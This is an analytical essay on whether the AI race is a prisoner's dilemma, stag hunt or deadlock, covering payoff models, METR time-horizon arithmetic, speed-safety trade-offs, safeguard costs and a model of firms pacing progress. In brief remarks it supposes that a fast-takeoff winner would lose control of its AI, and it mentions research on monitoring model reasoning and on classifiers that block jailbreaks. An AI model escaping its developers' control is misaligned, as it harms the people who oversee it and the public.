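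Grace's December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, works through an example with numbers. Each side loses 1 unit if it builds a weapon, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then supposes that any building at all carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, a loss of 10 units for each side. If the other side doesn't build, a side now has an expected payoff of −1 from building and 0 from not building. If the other side does build, the expected payoffs are −6 from building and −10 from not building. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

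Grace notes that a very low risk would restore the arms race and that a very high one would make building pointless. With these payoffs, the first happens below 45 percent and the second above 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a side should not build even if its rival does, because the small chance of escaping domination is worth less than the one unit of payoff it gives up by building.

The essay also has a richer model, in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In this model it can be best to go slowly even when the rival is racing at full speed, which the RAND model's assumptions rule out. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a side that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of being first. But half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and making the likely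 winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace says that these models "probably aren't very good", and offers them as evidence that the right speed is hard to guess.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) argues that even if companies and governments are racing to build AI, their incentives may not reward it. Chess champions might play chess intensely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Several cities might compete to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The developers' excuse that they have no choice but to race depends on what their incentives actually are. If they are mistaken about those incentives, better information could slow them down.

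### What leaders might put into the formula

The argument that rushing loses depends on what the people in charge believe and want, and they may think q is low. The August post reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each given probabilities of doom of 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the figure is "not zero". It concludes that, given the chief executives' own views, cooperation with China should be possible. But for someone who thinks doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is exactly the point at which rushing stops being worthwhile. Governments, which would have to sign any treaty, have mostly given no figure.

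Leaders may also care more about winning than the post supposes. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects to control the resources of the whole future could give winning more weight than doom, and that superintelligence might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Bostrom (2026) develops the second idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, and argues that for people now alive even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If a leader regards doom as only a third as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of doom rises to 75 percent.

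Taken further, this reply undermines the race argument itself. If a rival's well-behaved AI would also cure ageing, losing the race might do the loser little harm. Suppose it does none and D is still 9W. Below a risk of about 5 percent, both sides would then rather race than have everyone pause. Game theorists call this ordering, **T > P > R > S**, a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses it for the individual rounds of its game, which is a dilemma overall only when the risk of disaster can exceed about 13 percent. Players in a deadlock would not sign an agreement to stop, because they prefer to race. Competition would not be making them take more risk than they would jointly choose, although the public might still object to the risk.

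### What the words "arms race" assume

The AI race may turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma, but an analysis shouldn't start by assuming that it is one. Whether it is depends on the order of the payoffs, which in turn depends on q, W and D. Someone who begins by calling AI an arms race has assumed that order by analogy, usually without mentioning any of the three.

The Cold War analogy does not clearly settle whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The August post finds two games in the Cold War. Building nuclear weapons was a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that built them alone could take what it wanted from the other. Using them was a stag hunt, because a first strike would bring retaliation, though a country certain of being attacked would do better to strike first. The post holds that building superintelligence resembles the stag hunt. Ash, looking at the same history, thinks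 it resembles neither game. To decide between these views, we would have to answer the questions the analogy was meant to avoid, namely how likely the builder is to lose control and how bad that would be compared with winning.

Those questions can be answered without a past arms race. Tests of whether developers can control their current systems can provide evidence about q, and how much a lead in AI is worth and how long it lasts can provide evidence about W. D depends on what leaders care about, and researchers can ask them. The answers will be rough, and for a leader with D = 9W, the difference between an 8 and a 12 percent risk changes which game they are in.

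## Does the winner take all?

In a winner-take-all race, the first developer to reach some capability gets all or nearly all of the prize. This is the extreme form of premise 1, that being first is worth much more than being second. The race argument does not need the extreme form, but its conclusion depends heavily on how much the runner-up gets.

### How models describe the prize

The simplest approach is to assume a single winner, as Armstrong and colleagues did and RAND later did too. In the 2013 model, pure winner-take-all is e = 1, which gave two ignorant teams a 50 percent risk of disaster at µ = 1. The risk falls to 17 percent if the runner-up gets 40 percent of the winner's payoff, and to zero if it gets half. Similarly, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 70 in RAND's example turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

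Economists often use a contest model instead, in which each competitor's share of the prize depends on its effort relative to everyone else's. In the standard version, a developer that spends x against a rival's y gets x/(x + y) of the contested prize, V. If both spend the same amount, an extra dollar brings in V/(4x) dollars. Spending more stops being worthwhile when that return falls to one dollar, so each developer spends V/4. Two developers competing for 100 spend 25 each, or half the prize between them. If half of the 100 doesn't depend on who is ahead, V is only 50 and each spends 12.5.

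The fraction x/(x + y) can represent either a developer's share of V or its chance of winning all of V. A developer that cares only about its average payoff behaves the same either way. So splitting the prize does not weaken the incentive to race unless it also makes less of the prize depend on being ahead.

In a third kind of model, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, firms still compete, but there is no finish line and no single month decides the whole outcome. The leader and the follower both earn profits continuously, so a four-month lead is worth four months of the leader's extra profit, plus the value of whatever the leader can do in that time to stay ahead.

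In all these models, the modeler chooses how much of the prize depends on coming first, so anyone who thinks nearly all of it does has to show why.

### Does a lead feed on itself?

The main argument that AI itself leads to a winner-take-all outcome starts from the fact that AI can do AI research. According to this argument, the developer with the best AI can improve it fastest, so its lead grows until nobody can catch up. This doesn't rely on any past race, but the arithmetic supports it less than it seems to.

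METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach 27 hours. Suppose a developer follows the same path, three months behind the leader.

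1. In three months the leader makes 3/3.6 = 0.83 doublings.
2. It is therefore ahead by a factor of 2^0.83, or about **1.8 to 1**. When the leader is at 27 hours, the follower is at 15.
3. A year later, both horizons are ten times as long, at about 270 and 150 hours. The gap has grown from 12 hours to 120, but the ratio is still 1.8 to 1.

Exponential growth like this can already include AI that speeds up AI research, because growth is exponential when the speed of progress is proportional to the level a developer has reached. If both developers follow the same path, the ratio between them widens only if growth is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows the ratio for a three-month lag if the leader has doubled at the given rate for the last three months.

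| Leader's doubling time | Doublings in three months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 0.8 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1.8 months | 1.7 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.9 months | 3.3 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 weeks | 6.5 | 90 to 1 |

These ratios compare task lengths and may be a poor guide to power. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more reliable. It changed by less than 10 percent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A change of that size would keep the ratio in the first row between 1.7 and 1.9.

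Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times as large. But if AI can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may become faster than exponential. The larger economy's relative lead then increases. Trade complicates this, because a country with 25 percent of world output would fall behind the countries producing the other 75 percent if they traded among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output.

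The table also assumes that the follower stays three months behind while the leader speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once argued for winner-take-all from a similar assumption, but withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had argued that when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years gives the same advantage as a 30-year lead in the industrial era. He wrote that he had overlooked that leads measured in time also shrink when everyone's progress speeds up. He compares two developers to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. If most of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the follower needs less and less time to reach the leader's current position.

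In the example above, suppose the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. If each developer speeds up only once its own AI is good enough, the leader speeds up three months before the follower, and the ratio rises from 1.8 to 3.2. If a public discovery speeds up both on the same day, the follower is still 0.83 doublings behind, which is now a lag of six weeks, and the ratio stays at 1.8. The derivation therefore needs faster-than-exponential growth and a leader that keeps its cause private.

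Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would grow even exponentially. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that the final bottlenecks will probably be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where America's rivals may have the advantage. If they are right, a follower on the same path would gradually catch up in relative terms.

### From a lead to shutting rivals out

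To win, even a developer with a lead of 90 to 1 would still need what Bostrom calls a **decisive strategic advantage**, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". To turn a lead in capability into that advantage, it needs the power to stop its rivals from catching up, and to keep what it wins, it must also be willing to use that power.

Arbel and Tokson see only three ways for a country to win for good: conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, since many of the country's nuclear systems are not networked.

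In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate, including that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to build it is the best American strategy even after China reacts. Mateusz argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough to impose one's will, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These precedents are more about the willingness to use power than about having it, because the United States had the weapons to destroy any of those opponents but would not accept the consequences of doing so.

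In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks whether the winner would be willing to use its lead. Suppose the United States gets to human-level AI a year before China, and China responds with a crash programme. The United States could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, bomb them, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival systems arrive. Gwern thinks that governments would tend to choose something easy, and that asking the AI for a plan wouldn't help if the government refused to carry out any plan that would work. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan to bomb Moscow at once might have preserved the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, but, as Gwern points out, it was never going to happen.

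A country might avoid the problem by outgrowing its rivals peacefully, but Forethought concludes that this would probably take a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The government would have to block its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, even as they competed fiercely for those sales. Much of the new technology might also come from foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside whichever country leads in AI. Forethought thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips.

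A company has even less military power than a country, but it may not need any if it can capture a state instead of defeating one. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its own technology.

### Patents, platforms and the bomb

People who skip these steps are often thinking of past winners. Patents are the weakest comparison, since their monopoly comes from the law. Platforms such as social networks are a better comparison because they have network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product more valuable to the others, so the largest platform tends to stay the largest. Arbel and Tokson find few such effects in AI products, whose users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience. But they admit that there are strong arguments on both sides. For example, a popular model might collect more data from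 its users and so improve faster.

The atomic bomb is the precedent that matters most for states. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the bomb was unusual because a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. By contrast, when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. No one won the races for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power, either. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies.

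The bomb is also a poor example of winner-take-all. The American monopoly helped end the Second World War, but it lasted only until 1949, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Alexander's argument is also weak because his list is itself a set of precedents, and someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will choose different ones. He also wrote, when GPT-4 was new, that a country two years behind would merely have slightly worse AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold in two years, which is the difference between a 16-minute task and a 27-hour one.

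Alexander's distinction between technologies that have a threshold and those that improve by degrees is more useful, because we can apply it to AI without historical precedents. Measured capability has risen by degrees so far, but a gradual rise could still cross a threshold in what AI allows its owner to do. Alexander makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks the winner of such a fast race would probably not control what it had built.

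### Leads in late 2026

Today's leads are small. On October 23, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot at 55, and the flagship models of OpenAI and Google at 53 each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On December 3, Anthropic also led a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, with Claude Fable 5.2. But first place is not secure. In May, Arbel and Tokson observed that the labs were changing places on the leaderboards every month.

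Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, indicate roughly how fast capabilities spread beyond the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

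How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The lag also changes over time. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi went from 3 points behind the leader in October to 11 or 12 behind the top closed models in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

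Leads this short make it hard to argue that anyone has already won. But the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, three months now bring as much progress as six did before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so Kimi's 64 days may represent a larger gap in capability.

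METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. The difference between 2 and 1.4 may not mean that Anthropic is pulling away. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's two other explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

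METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. That supports the first step of the derivation, that AI speeds up AI research, but a single doubling of speed is not yet sustained acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether better AI would keep accelerating its own improvement even with a fixed supply of chips. He thinks the speed-up refutes the strongest claims that a chip shortage would prevent any acceleration, because growth in computing power had not sped up. Chips could still become the bottleneck later, and he concludes that it "could go either way".

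The derivation also required the leader to keep its discoveries private, and there is some direct evidence of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public comparisons also leave out the labs' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when those models are included. Rivals learn a lot from a product they can buy, test and imitate. A company that kept its best AI for its own research would give them much less to copy, and its lead would not appear in any public index.

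## Does more speed mean less safety?

The race argument holds only if developers can gain a lead by giving up safety, which is premise 2. Armstrong and colleagues built this premise into their model by scoring each team on capability minus safety (c − s). But a developer can trade safety for speed in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Budget.** Money, staff and chips that go to safety are not available for making models more capable.
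2. **Testing time.** A developer that tests a finished model for another month releases it a month later.
3. **Safeguard cost.** A safeguard can make the product worse, for example by slowing it down or making it refuse harmless requests.
4. **Early release.** A developer can deploy a system before it understands the risks, when waiting would have taught it more.

The budget trade-off follows from scarcity alone, so no past race is needed to show that it holds for any developer already using everything it has. But scarcity doesn't determine how large the sacrifice is. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a rough guess that InstructGPT, the company's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share for a larger model.

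Time is scarce, but a test delays a release only if it cannot run alongside other work. Whether safeguards make a model less useful, and whether releasing it early makes it less safe, depends on the technology. Scarcity gives no reason to expect a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon to be worse at accounting. Nor does it imply that waiting makes a system safer, since developers also learn about risks by watching people use their products.

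A safety method can do well on one of these trade-offs and badly on another. According to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, training advanced AIs to have human values would reduce performance very little and wouldn't cost much money, but would probably take longer to get working than other approaches.

### A speed bonus for careless developers

The model in *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, combines the budget trade-off with a direct penalty in speed. Careless developers avoid the cost of safety, c per round, and move at a speed s above the safe developers' 1, so they finish a race of W rounds in W/s rounds. The first to finish gets a prize, B, and developers who tie share it. A careless developer may suffer a disaster, with probability p, and lose everything it has gained. The risk is private, in that the disaster doesn't harm the rival. (In the short race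 described below, sharing the risk among the racers leaves the results unchanged.)

Suppose the race is short and the prize is huge, so c hardly matters. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, which means a prize won in half the time is worth twice as much.

1. Two safe developers tie, and each gets B/2W per round.
2. Two careless developers also tie, but sooner. Each can expect (1 − p) × sB/2W.
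3. Both are therefore better off if both are safe when **p > 1 − 1/s**.
4. A careless developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and can expect (1 − p) × sB/W. The safe one gets nothing.
5. In the model, developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better. Safety spreads if its payoffs against the two types of rival add up to more than the payoffs of carelessness, which happens when **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**.

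Between the two thresholds, developers end up careless although all of them would be better off if all were safe.

| Speed of careless developers (s) | Safety is jointly better above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

A larger speed bonus makes carelessness more common, but it also narrows the range of risk levels in which carelessness is a mistake for the group, because a quick prize is worth more risk to everyone. The range is widest, from almost 0 to 67 percent, when s is only slightly above 1. At exactly 1 it disappears, because safe and careless developers then tie. So even a tiny speed bonus creates the problem, as long as the faster developer takes the whole prize. The winner-take-all prize contributes at least as much to this as the trade-off between speed and safety does.

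The conclusion can reverse if the prize is very far off. Developers then depend on the income from each round, and the speed bonus no longer affects the thresholds. Safety becomes the norm, and when disasters are unlikely, developers are more careful than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that case.

They say they used a model because there was not yet enough data on the race. That is a good reason to use one, but it leaves s without an estimate. Their usual value of 1.5 is an illustration, and they make s greater than 1 because safety procedures and ethical approvals take time and effort. They also mention that unsafe behaviour, once detected, might lengthen the race, but the model leaves this possibility out.

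### Deploying before the risks are understood

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models early release and allows the trade-off between speed and safety to be sharp or mild. Two states seek a strategic advantage from a dangerous technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

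The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster, so e measures enmity, as in the 2013 model. In one example, e is 0.3 and the better-understood version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. One state starts at level 2. The other starts at level 1, the lowest, so it has no safer version to deploy. Their choices depend on how dangerous the most capable version is.

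| Risk from the most capable version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | deploys it | deploys it | deploy it |
| About 17–20% | deploys the safer version | waits | deploy it |
| Above about 20% | waits | waits | deploy the safer version |

When the model allows several equilibria, the table shows the least dangerous one. A sharper trade-off makes the states more cautious, so safety research can backfire by softening the trade-off. If researchers reduce the most capable version's risk from 21 to 16 percent, both states deploy it at once, and by the paper's numbers the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying their riskiest version.

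A state's place in the race matters too. Suppose both states are at level 2 and waiting for the technology to become safe. Each has an even chance of getting there first, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. If one of them instead tries the safer version, it takes a risk d of disaster and has a probability r of ending the race one way or the other. The attempt raises that state's expected payoff by re/2, while the risk of disaster lowers it by d, so waiting is better only if d is greater than re/2. If r is one half, the attempt is worthwhile up to a risk of 7.5 percent when e is 0.3, and up to 15 percent when e is 0.6.

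A laggard that wants to compete immediately has to use a version of the technology it barely understands. It waits if its technology is too poor to give it a fair chance of winning, or if it can tolerate losing. Otherwise it gambles, and catching up can then make the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this only under certain conditions, though it also appeared in many of their numerical examples. The result complicates the usual view that the closest races are the most dangerous.

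One of the model's assumptions is that states learn to make a technology safer by waiting. The paper relies on precedents as evidence that such trade-offs between speed and safety are common. President Eisenhower, for example, allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it easier to stop an invasion quickly, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely. The precedent is good evidence about the command of nuclear weapons, but applying the model to AI requires evidence that AI developers face a similar choice.

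### Work that pays for itself

Critics of premise 2 can point out that much safety work makes products better. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Human evaluators even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion.

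Failures are also expensive, because customers leave and an insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to charge careless developers more. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had taken more precautions with some of their systems, if only to avoid bad publicity. But it adds that before a release, a company is more aware of a faster rival than of an accident that may never happen.

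Some research serves both safety and speed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved models' alignment by adding synthetic data to their ordinary training, with only a marginal effect on their general capabilities. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, found only a weak and variable relationship between a model's ability and how much its written reasoning reveals about how it reaches its answers. One model that was easy to monitor had lost a good deal of performance.

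These examples show that safety work as a whole may be profitable, but Premise 2 is about the next unit of it. Suppose each week of safety work before a release costs a developer 10 in lost sales. The first week brings in 30 by fixing faults that would have annoyed every customer, the second brings in 15, the third 6 and the fourth 2. All four weeks would bring in 53 and cost 40, so safety pays on average. But a developer that cares only about its income stops after the second week, because the third costs more than it earns. It would still skip the third week if that week would also spare the public a harm worth 20, and the dispute is about safety work of this kind.

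The developer does the first two weeks of safety work without any regulation or treaty. A monopolist would also stop after the second week. As Leike notes, developers have reasons to avoid costly alignment methods even without competition, since every day of delay loses sales. Competition reduces safety only if it makes the developer stop earlier. If a rival raises the cost of a week's delay from 10 to 16, the developer stops after the first week. But if customers can leave for the rival after a failure, the second week might be worth 20 instead of 15, and the developer would still do it. Scarcity alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

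Leike offers one piece of evidence that caution can lose a developer customers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those competitors. He adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

### What safeguards cost

Developers have measured the extra computing and refusals caused by safeguards more often than the other trade-offs. Anthropic uses separate AI models called classifiers to block attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 (0.38 percent). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a check that uses little computing screens all traffic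 and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. This system's extra computing was 3.5 percent of the previous generation's, and it refused 0.05 percent of requests.

A safeguard can evidently become much cheaper within a year. This is a reason not to treat the trade-off as constant, as the expression c − s does. But the research behind that saving had to come out of some budget, and the saving applies to only one kind of protection, so the next safeguard may be much more expensive.

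Training a model to be safer can reduce its other abilities, a loss that researchers call a safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety training data, in which better safety came with a greater loss of general ability. The survey defines the tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which makes a finding about some methods true of all of them by definition. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses a better definition, the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so there is no tax if the score stays the same or rises. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which reviews the evidence, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

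Canale examines how the safety burden changes as models grow. In his reanalysis of experiments on small text classifiers, the computing needed to bring successful attacks below 10 percent grew as the 0.6 power of model size. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much computing, so the defence took a shrinking share of any budget that grew in proportion to model size. Other risks gave different results, and Canale makes no claim about today's frontier models. He also proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the risk whose burden grows fastest eventually determines whether safety keeps up, so a favourable average across risks can be misleading.

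When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it published a rarer kind of comparison, between versions of a model trained with and without a safety measure. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The company then tested whether the model could take control of software such as the Linux kernel by exploiting recently disclosed flaws. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the data left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same test, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent and V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's competitor DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent.

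Moonshot gave up first place over DeepSeek on this test for the sake of safety. But the company set out to reduce hacking ability, so the lost points mainly measure how well the safeguard worked. The downside would be any loss in ordinary coding ability, and Maier's account compares results with and without the safeguard only for hacking. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. It is clearly still strong at coding, though it might have been stronger without the safeguard.

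The difference of 9.5 points may also be less reliable than it looks. All four hacking scores match a 21-task test with 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the removal, which could easily be chance. Results also vary widely between tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required running code of the attacker's choice on the target. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 managed that on none, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. To check the effect of the removal, outsiders would need both the released version and the one trained without the removal.

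### How long testing takes

Testing time is harder to measure from outside. Leike wrote that turning GPT-3 into an aligned product, from collecting examples to final human evaluations, took about nine months. By around the start of 2023, he wrote, OpenAI could produce a "pretty good model" in three. The company saved time by reusing data and code, so the shorter schedule doesn't show that it had become less careful. Leike also warned that the saving might not last, because more capable models will need new methods once people struggle to judge their work.

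Using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, we can estimate how far such a schedule would set a developer back in a race. If the developer starts the process only when its model is otherwise finished, and a rival on the same path skips it, a nine-month delay would leave the rival's model with a time horizon 5.7 times as long. A three-month delay would leave it 1.8 times as long, and a one-month delay 1.2 times. The same delay therefore puts a developer further behind now that progress is faster, even if the tests take no longer than before.

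Some testing causes no delay. Anthropic tested its newer classifiers for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which customers were already using. A company can do this with a safeguard that can be added after release, but not with a test meant to decide whether to release the model.

These figures don't show whether developers shorten their tests when a rival gets close, as the race argument predicts. To find out, we would need dated records of the same tests on successive models, and of what the developer knew about its rivals at the time. Even then, a fall in testing time from three months to one might not mean less testing if AI now ran the tests three times as fast.

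## Will developers race if they can watch each other and slow down?

The teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. A real developer can watch a rival, slow down, and speed up again if the rival doesn't follow. Fudenberg and Koh build their model around that ability in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when profit-seeking firms would hold AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to, which is the question behind the 2026 calls to slow down.

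### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a hazard rate, a probability per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Firms at the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing at speed g.

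A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a yearly rate r.

Suppose that r is 0.10, α − β is 0.05 and g is 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold.

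1. If both pace, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 2.5 percent a year. Each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.075, or 13.3 times its current yearly profit.
2. If both race, profits grow by 5 percent a year, but the hazard, λ (lambda), works like an extra discount rate. Each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).
3. The two values are equal when **λ = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.025**, a risk of about 2.5 percent a year.

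Above a hazard of 2.5 percent, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each chooses for itself. Fudenberg and Koh give two cutoffs for those separate choices. Pacing can be an equilibrium once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the same 2.5 percent. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 7.5 percent if α is 0.15 and β is 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
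|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | only racing |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | racing or pacing |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | racing or pacing |
| 8% | 13.3 | 7.7 | only pacing |

The upper cutoff is set by a firm at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. Each year of pacing instead of racing costs the leader about (1 − g)α, or 7.5 percent, of its later profits. Pacing also removes that year's hazard, because only the leader's capability creates danger. When the hazard is above 7.5 percent, the leader therefore gains by slowing down even though its rival won't. If both firms slow down, each also faces less progress from the other, so pacing costs only 2.5 percent.

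The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range of hazards in which firms can be stuck in a race they both dislike depends on how much a rival's progress hurts them. At a hazard of 2 percent, both firms prefer racing to mutual pacing, so competition isn't to blame. (The public may not share that preference, because the only cost of a disaster in the model is the firms' lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took social losses into account would find pacing easier.) At 5 percent, racing costs each firm a quarter of its value, but each will still race if it expects the other to. The race argument correctly describes one possible outcome in that range, but mutual pacing is also an equilibrium there.

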